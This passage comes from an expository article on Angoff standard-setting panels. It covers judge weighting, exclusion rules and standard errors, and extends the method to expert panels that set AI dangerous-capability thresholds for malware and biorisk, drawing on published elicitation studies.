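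Performance weighting's advantage came from its narrower ranges. On the questions held back, it was less well calibrated than equal weighting. Robert Clemen had earlier questioned the method after finding no clear advantage when he tested it on questions that hadn't been used to set the weights. The evidence therefore supports performance weights only where a narrower range of uncertainty is worth some loss of calibration.

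An Angoff panel could use items from past examinations as seed questions. Judges would estimate how often borderline examinees answered each item correctly, and the board would compare the estimates with the actual rates. This would measure how well judges predict performance, but no seed question can measure whether a judge's standard is too high or too low. If a board gives the best predictors more weight, it also gives them more say over the separate issue of how much a beginner ought to know.

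A board could give each judge the same influence on the standard by converting each judge's total into the ability it implies and averaging those abilities with equal weights. It would then use measured item difficulties to convert the average into a cut score for any set of items. This works only for judges whose ratings express a standard, so it would not correct for a judge who answered at random.

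Cooke's system can also put most of the weight on one or two experts. If one expert has all the weight, the effective number of judges is 1 and the standard error of the cut score equals the full standard deviation between judges, 7.2 points in the example. One expert's well-calibrated range may describe the uncertainty in a risk assessment well, but a pass mark set by one judge lacks the protection a panel is meant to provide.

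### Rules fixed in advance and minority views

In the table of five judges, the cut score ranges from 59.5 to 64.5, depending on the rule. A board that picks a rule after seeing those figures can choose a pass rate while appearing to make a technical decision. To prevent this, the board should write down the rule before collecting any ratings, including the measure, the threshold, the round it applies to and how many times it will be applied. If the rule is based on consistency, the analyst can apply it using each judge's consistency score, without seeing the judge's cut score.

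A judge may be excluded for reasons unrelated to their cut score, such as missing the training, leaving half the items unrated or admitting to picturing the average candidate. The board should still decide beforehand which reasons it will accept, because organisers may look harder for faults in a judge whose cut score they dislike.

Distance from the mean is a poor reason to drop a judge because the judge may hold a minority view that the board deliberately included on the panel. Suppose eight hospital doctors set cut scores of 56, 58, 59, 60, 60, 61, 62 and 64, and one family doctor sets 74. The mean is 61.6 and the standard deviation is 5.2, so a rule that drops judges more than 1.96 standard deviations from the mean excludes anyone above 71.7. The family doctor is removed, and the cut score falls to 60. If a second family doctor had also chosen 74, the upper limit would be 75.1, so both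 would stay and the cut score would be 62.8.

Removing such a judge can be defensible when the minority view rests on a factual mistake. If the family doctor expects 90 per cent of borderline candidates to answer a question correctly and only 40 per cent do, examination results can show the error. If the doctor knows the success rates and still believes that new doctors must do better, the disagreement is about the standard. *Angoff anchor statements* notes that judges may disagree because they are evaluating different groups of candidates, which suggests investigating before excluding anyone. It also warns that having to justify an outlying judgment may influence judges. Asking only the extreme judges to explain their judgments may therefore push them towards the middle, so it is better to ask everyone the same questions.

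*Module 22 Standard setting II Contemporary Methods* (2025), a training text from the National Council on Measurement in Education, quotes the 1999 American testing standards, which call for a full description of how experts were selected and how their judgments were obtained. Removing judges after the meeting is part of that selection, so a board should report how many it removed and why, the cut score with and without them, and how many examinees would pass under one cut score but not the other. Those who adopt the pass mark can then see how much the exclusion changes the results, if at all.

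The standard error also has to reflect the screening. An analyst can draw many panels at random from the full list of judges, allowing the same judge to appear more than once, and apply the screening rule to each panel. The standard deviation of the resulting cut scores estimates the error of the whole procedure, including variation in who gets removed. With only a few judges, this estimate is rough and usually somewhat too small, but it doesn't treat the judges who passed the screening as the only ones the board invited.

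## What these standards would require of a small AI threshold panel

The studies so far concern examinations that people take. The same method could help set the test score at which an AI system is judged to have a dangerous capability, such as helping criminals write working malware. The borderline examinee would become a borderline system, one that only just has the capability. Each judge on the panel would estimate the probability that this system would complete each task in a test, and the average of their estimates would be the threshold.

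No one appears to have published an Angoff study of this kind, but researchers have used other methods to ask experts to link AI test results to danger. Those studies give some idea of how many experts would take part and how much they would disagree.

### Expert panels on AI tests and danger

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study on malware by SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. The researchers chose five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. For each task, cybersecurity experts assumed that it was the hardest one an AI system could solve and estimated a criminal group's chance of successfully creating malware with that system's help. They knew that the chance without AI was put at 25 per cent. They rated each task alone, discussed it and rated it again, all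 within 15 minutes. Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and seven rated every task. The researchers later excluded two experts who had misinterpreted the question.

The experts started from a task and estimated the danger. This is not the Angoff method, in which judges would start from a defined level of danger and estimate performance on each task. A policymaker could still turn the ratings into a threshold by deciding what chance of criminals succeeding is too high and finding the task at which the ratings reach that chance.

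The experts worked in two separate groups. The table gives each group's average rating after discussion, calculated from the individual ratings the researchers published.

| Fastest human team's time on the task | Group A (%) | Group B (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28.3 | 27.0 | 1.3 |
| 42 minutes | 41.5 | 27.7 | 13.8 |
| 123 minutes | 39.0 | 30.0 | 9.0 |
| 244 minutes | 58.3 | 33.0 | 25.3 |
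| 330 minutes | 71.7 | 38.0 | 33.7 |

If the policymaker's limit were 35 per cent, Group A's ratings would put the threshold at the task that took the best human team 42 minutes, and Group B's would put it at the task that took 330 minutes. If the limit were 50 per cent, Group B's threshold would be beyond all five tasks.

For the hardest task, the five final ratings were 70, 70, 75, 38 and 38. They average 58.2, but no expert gave a rating near that. The standard error is 8.3 points by the usual formula, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 35 to 81.

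SaferAI's next study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), was larger. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They rated up to ten factors in ransomware attacks on small businesses, such as the number of attackers and the chance of getting into a network, at five levels of AI capability. They did this in two rounds, with an online workshop in between. The estimates went into a model of yearly financial losses, so this was not an Angoff study either.

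The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder. One expert gave the same estimate for a factor at every level of task difficulty, like the constant judge in the earlier example. Another apparently overlooked the starting value for a world without AI and gave a figure one third as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the model's exact numbers for decisions.

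The largest of these panels considered biological risk. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. The participants estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people, under current conditions and under 13 scenarios about AI capabilities. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The researchers set the test levels themselves and asked only what would follow from reaching them, so no judge estimated how a borderline system would perform. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, charts 95 per cent intervals around the experts' medians. These intervals show how much the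 median might change with a different group of experts, and individual experts can differ by much more.

### Five judges and 20 tasks

None of these studies provides variance components for an Angoff panel on AI. The design below therefore uses those from the medical examination that Kassab and colleagues studied: 52.64 for judges, 209.50 for the interaction between judges and questions, and 58.94 for questions. The results illustrate the arithmetic and do not predict what an AI panel would find.

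With five judges and 20 tasks, the error variance for fixed tasks is

52.64 / 5 + 209.50 / 100 = 12.62

so the standard error is 3.6 percentage points. If the tasks stand for a larger pool, 58.94 / 20 = 2.95 has to be added, and the standard error is 3.9 points.

| Judges | Tasks | Fixed tasks (points) | Random tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 40 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 20 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
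| 16 | 20 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 60 | 20 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 5, with twice the standard deviation between judges | 20 | 6.6 | 6.9 |

Because there are only five judges, the 95 per cent interval for fixed tasks extends about 10 points either side of the cut score, or two tasks on a 20-task test. If the panel's average were 70 per cent, or 14 tasks, the interval would run from 12 tasks to 16.

Reducing the error to 2 points would take 16 judges with fixed tasks and 60 with random ones. Reducing it to 1 point would take 64 judges with fixed tasks. With 20 random tasks, no number of judges would be enough, because the choice of tasks alone contributes 1.7 points. The test would need at least 59 random tasks to make an error of 1 point possible.

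The tasks count as fixed only while the threshold applies to these 20. If developers later replace them, for instance because solutions have appeared online and AI systems have learned from them, a threshold carried over to the new tasks would also include error from the choice of tasks.

Unlike students, AI systems can also take the same test many times, which affects the rule that the error in a cut score should be at most half the standard error of measurement. A system that solves 70 per cent of 20 tasks on average has a standard error of measurement of up to 10.2 points in a single run, so five judges would meet the rule easily. Averaging over ten runs reduces this to about 3.2 points, and meeting the rule would then take about 25 judges. The threshold is equally uncertain in both cases, but after ten runs that uncertainty is the main source of doubt about whether the system is above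 or below the threshold.

### Why the medical figures may not transfer

The lecturers taught the course, knew the students and had trained together. An AI panel would have to imagine a system that may not exist yet and decide what makes it dangerous. Its members would probably differ more in severity than the lecturers did, so the table includes a row with twice the standard deviation. AI tasks can also vary more in difficulty than the questions in one examination, as the pilot's range of 7 minutes to five and a half hours suggests, and this would increase the error for random tasks.

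As a rough comparison, the judge component is about 81 and the interaction component about 52 for the five pilot experts with published ratings on all five tasks. A panel of five like them would have a fixed-task standard error of 4.1 points on 20 tasks, not far from the borrowed figure. But these experts had discussed each task before their final ratings, and they were estimating the danger from a system, not how a borderline system would perform.

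The comparison also hides the pilot's most important result, that almost all the variation between experts was between the two groups. Averaged over the five tasks, the three experts in Group A gave 47.7 per cent and the two in Group B gave 30.8 per cent. If each group counts as one panel, this 16.9-point difference implies a standard error of 16.9 / √2, or about 12 points, for a single panel's average. This estimate could be wrong by a large factor because it comes from only two groups, but it shows how much error a calculation based only on judges and tasks might miss.

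Some of that gap may have come from discussion. According to Murray and colleagues, Group A concluded that a system able to solve such hard tasks would greatly help criminals with limited skills. Group B thought that isolated puzzles had little to do with the messy work of making real malware. One of its members wrote that the discussion had shifted their attention from how hard the task was to how closely it resembled a real network. The organisers had spread people from the same organisation across the groups, so an obvious difference in background is unlikely to explain the gap. However, chance could easily produce a difference between groups this small.

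The wording of the question may also have contributed. Experts in the pilot asked whether the system could solve the task once or consistently, and whether it needed one attempt or several. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated the ransomware study with language models in place of experts and traced a systematic gap between the models and the human panel to an ambiguity in one question. The estimates became consistent after they clarified it. Before the first rating, an Angoff panel would need to settle details such as how many attempts the borderline system gets and what tools it can use.

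### When there are few qualified experts

If a panel includes a large share of all the qualified people, fewer are left who could have made the result different. Statisticians allow for this with the finite-pool correction. For a panel of n judges drawn at random from a pool of N, it is

corrected error variance = error variance × (1 − n / N)

The correction applies to the terms for judges and their interaction with tasks. It does not reduce the error from the choice of tasks.

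| Qualified experts in the pool | Standard error with 5 judges, fixed tasks (points) | Judges needed for an error of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.1 | 9 |
| 50 | 3.4 | 12 |
| Very many | 3.6 | 16 |

If all 20 people in the smallest pool served, the corrected error would be zero. That would be correct as a measure of how far the cut score could move if other members of the same pool had served, but it would not cover other sources of error. The same 20 people might give different ratings a month later, and they might share a mistaken belief about how AI systems work. The correction is also inappropriate if the threshold should reflect what competent experts in general would say, including those who will enter the field next year, because the present 20 are then a sample.

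It also assumes a random draw, but experts choose whether to join. In the ransomware study, 34 of the 43 people approached did not take part. Suppose the nine who agreed would set a threshold of 70 per cent and the other 34 would set 60. The average for the whole pool would be about 62, so the panel would be 8 points too high, and neither the standard error nor the correction would show it. A panel could roughly estimate this bias by asking those who decline to rate two or three tasks.

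The number of qualified judges depends on the question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, 2026) reports the views of 272 experts on AI risks in general, including which sectors are most vulnerable. Far fewer people know both AI and cybersecurity well enough to judge a hacking task, a shortage that Murray and colleagues list among the limitations of their study.

Organisers might enlarge the pool of judges by including skilled forecasters who are not specialists. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, such forecasters predicted the results of a laboratory trial with AI more accurately than biosecurity and virology experts did. This is a reason to include some of them when judges have to predict performance. It has less bearing on how much danger is acceptable, which is a question of values.

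### Few tasks, and difficulty data from AI systems

Checking a judge with van der Linden's index of consistency requires measured difficulties. The Nottingham study got these from 358 students. For AI tasks, they have to come from AI systems, and there are far fewer of those. The published results that Lorenz and Fritz used covered 20 AI agents on Cybench and 10 on BountyBench, a set of tasks based on real software vulnerabilities.

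The success rate of 20 independent agents on a task could have a standard error of 11 percentage points, as it could for 20 examinees near a cut score. The agents are not independent, since many are built on models from the same few companies. If the results of any two agents on a task had a correlation of .2, 20 agents would be about as informative as four independent ones. Such data would make it hard to tell a confused judge from a good one, let alone to weight judges differently.

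Running one system a hundred times on each task would give its success rates to within about 5 percentage points, but another system with the same total might succeed on different tasks. *Position*, a 2025 paper on the theory of AI evaluation, points out that nearly all current evaluations average the results over tasks, which treats every task as equally informative about capability. An Angoff cut score does the same. A system that solves 14 tasks because it is good at cryptography may be less dangerous than one that solves 14 because it is good at breaking into websites. If the judges think so, the panel should set separate thresholds for the two kinds of task.

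Human results are a possible substitute. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took on each task, and Murray and colleagues report that AI systems that fail the faster tasks rarely solve the slower ones. Some of their experts objected that a task can take a long time because it is tedious rather than difficult. BountyBench had no reliable measure of difficulty, so the ransomware study's researchers ranked its tasks with a language model, using four methods, and asked one expert to check part of the ranking. Disagreement with such a ranking would not show that a judge is wrong.

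When the threshold lies above the ability of every existing system, there are no borderline results, so the difficulties have to be extrapolated. Lorenz and Fritz had language models predict the success rates of AI agents from the results of other agents. On one benchmark, the models made their largest errors where an agent outperformed every agent they had been shown. The models' accuracy came mostly from knowing which agents they were judging, and a description of the benchmark alone added very little. Human experts may reason differently, but an Angoff panel would have to rate a hypothetical system without a name or a track record.

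### Standards that may age between sittings

An AI panel, unlike a medical school, can't repeat a standard-setting exercise after six months and assume that the subject has hardly changed. In the biological-risk study, most participants expected AI to match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. This suggests that the experts' picture of current AI systems was out of date, though it doesn't prove that they misjudged the danger of that capability. An Angoff judge with the same picture might underestimate a borderline system's chance of success on many tasks, which would make the threshold too low.

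Views about the danger can change too. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's later study slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak after learning the results of the laboratory trial. Their forecasts also moved closer together, but the trial alone may not have caused this, because participants had also seen each other's forecasts. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other, and Murray and colleagues expect their risk models to need constant updating.

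A second sitting six months later would therefore mix ordinary inconsistency with justified changes of mind. The same judges could measure the inconsistency by rating the tasks again after two or three weeks, before much has changed. Ideally they would also rate some new tasks of the same kind, so that they cannot rely on memory. A later panel could check whether the threshold has aged by rating some of the original tasks against the original definition of the borderline system. If its ratings differ from the first panel's by more than short-term inconsistency and the change of judges would explain, the threshold needs revising.

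*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a paper on good practice in AI evaluation, says developers should agree on capability thresholds at the design stage and not debate them during the evaluation. Otherwise, a developer whose system has just passed a threshold could find reasons to raise it. The panel can follow this advice and still revise thresholds regularly if it sets the review date in advance and applies any new threshold only to later evaluations.

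### What a panel should publish

The pilot shows why a panel should publish every judge's rating of every task, from before and after discussion. Its table of individual ratings made it possible to calculate the gap between the groups, which the combined average of 58.2 does not show. But although seven experts rated all the tasks, the table gives only five ratings for each of the last three, so readers cannot tell how the exclusions changed the result. The average for the hardest task would have been 52.4 if both missing ratings had been 38, and 63.0 if both had been 75.

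A panel should therefore write its exclusion rule before anyone rates a task. Misunderstanding the question is a good reason to exclude someone, but the pilot's organisers confirmed it only in conversations after the workshop. A few practice tasks with written explanations would reveal most misunderstandings in time to correct them. The panel should also report the threshold with and without anyone it excludes.

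The threshold needs an interval based on independent ratings and Student's t distribution. A coefficient of agreement cannot replace the interval. Like G and Φ, it could rise simply because the tasks varied more in difficulty, even if the threshold were no more certain. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) proposes a minimum agreement of .80 for scoring that decides whether an AI system may be deployed. That proposal is about scoring AI systems' work, but someone might also apply it to a threshold panel.

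The last requirement is a second panel, with a different facilitator, that works independently but uses the same written definition. With the borrowed variances, the average of two panels of five would have a standard error of 2.5 points, the same as one panel of ten, so splitting ten experts loses no precision. Splitting them also reveals disagreement that a single panel cannot detect. If two panels of five differed only in their judges, their thresholds would usually be within about 12 points of each other. A larger gap would suggest that the panels had understood the task or the danger differently, and the organisers should then publish both thresholds and investigate before averaging them.

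Five experts are too few to meet these requirements. Ten could meet them, but the interval would still extend more than 5 points either side of the threshold.

### Whether a precautionary threshold needs less precision

Someone might object that this is too demanding. If a missed danger could kill many people and a false alarm means a few weeks of extra testing, a developer should set the threshold low and not worry about a few points.

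Missing a dangerous system and flagging a safe one need not count equally, and a low threshold that only triggers further tests can tolerate a large error. But a less precise cut score needs a larger safety margin. Suppose a panel sets a cut score of 70 per cent, and the developer wants to be 95 per cent sure that the threshold it uses is no higher than the average cut score of comparable panels. With fixed tasks, the developer would have to subtract 7.6 points if the panel had five judges and 3.5 points if it had 16. If the judges' standard deviation were twice as large, a panel of five would need a margin of 14 points, and more safe systems would trigger further tests.

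Precision can become more valuable as misses become more harmful. Suppose the loss from an error grows in proportion to its size, and errors are normally distributed. If thresholds that are too high and too low cause equal loss per point, the expected loss with the best possible margin is 0.8 times the standard error, in units of the loss from a threshold one point too low. If a threshold that is too high causes nine times as much loss per point, the expected loss is 1.75 times the standard error, so each point removed from the standard error prevents more than twice as much loss. Recruiting more experts may still not be worthwhile, particularly if it delays a threshold that is needed now. In that case, a provisional threshold from five judges, with a wide margin and an early review date, is better than none.

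A margin based on the standard error does not protect against an error that the whole panel shares. In the pilot, the two groups were 34 points apart on the hardest task, several times the margin of 7.6. A second panel is therefore at least as important for a precautionary threshold as for any other.

Judges should give their best estimates and leave the developer or regulator to subtract a published margin. If some judges quietly lower their ratings to be safe and others don't, the panel will differ more in severity and nobody will know how much the final figure has been lowered for safety. American state boards do something similar when they adjust the passing scores that teacher-licensing panels recommend.

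The word "conservative" can also mislead here. Murray and colleagues call Group B's low estimates of danger a conservative lower bound, and the ransomware study uses the word in the same sense for language models that predicted less harm than the human experts did. Low estimates of danger lead to a high threshold, so a developer who adopted the panel that was more conservative in this sense would take less precaution.
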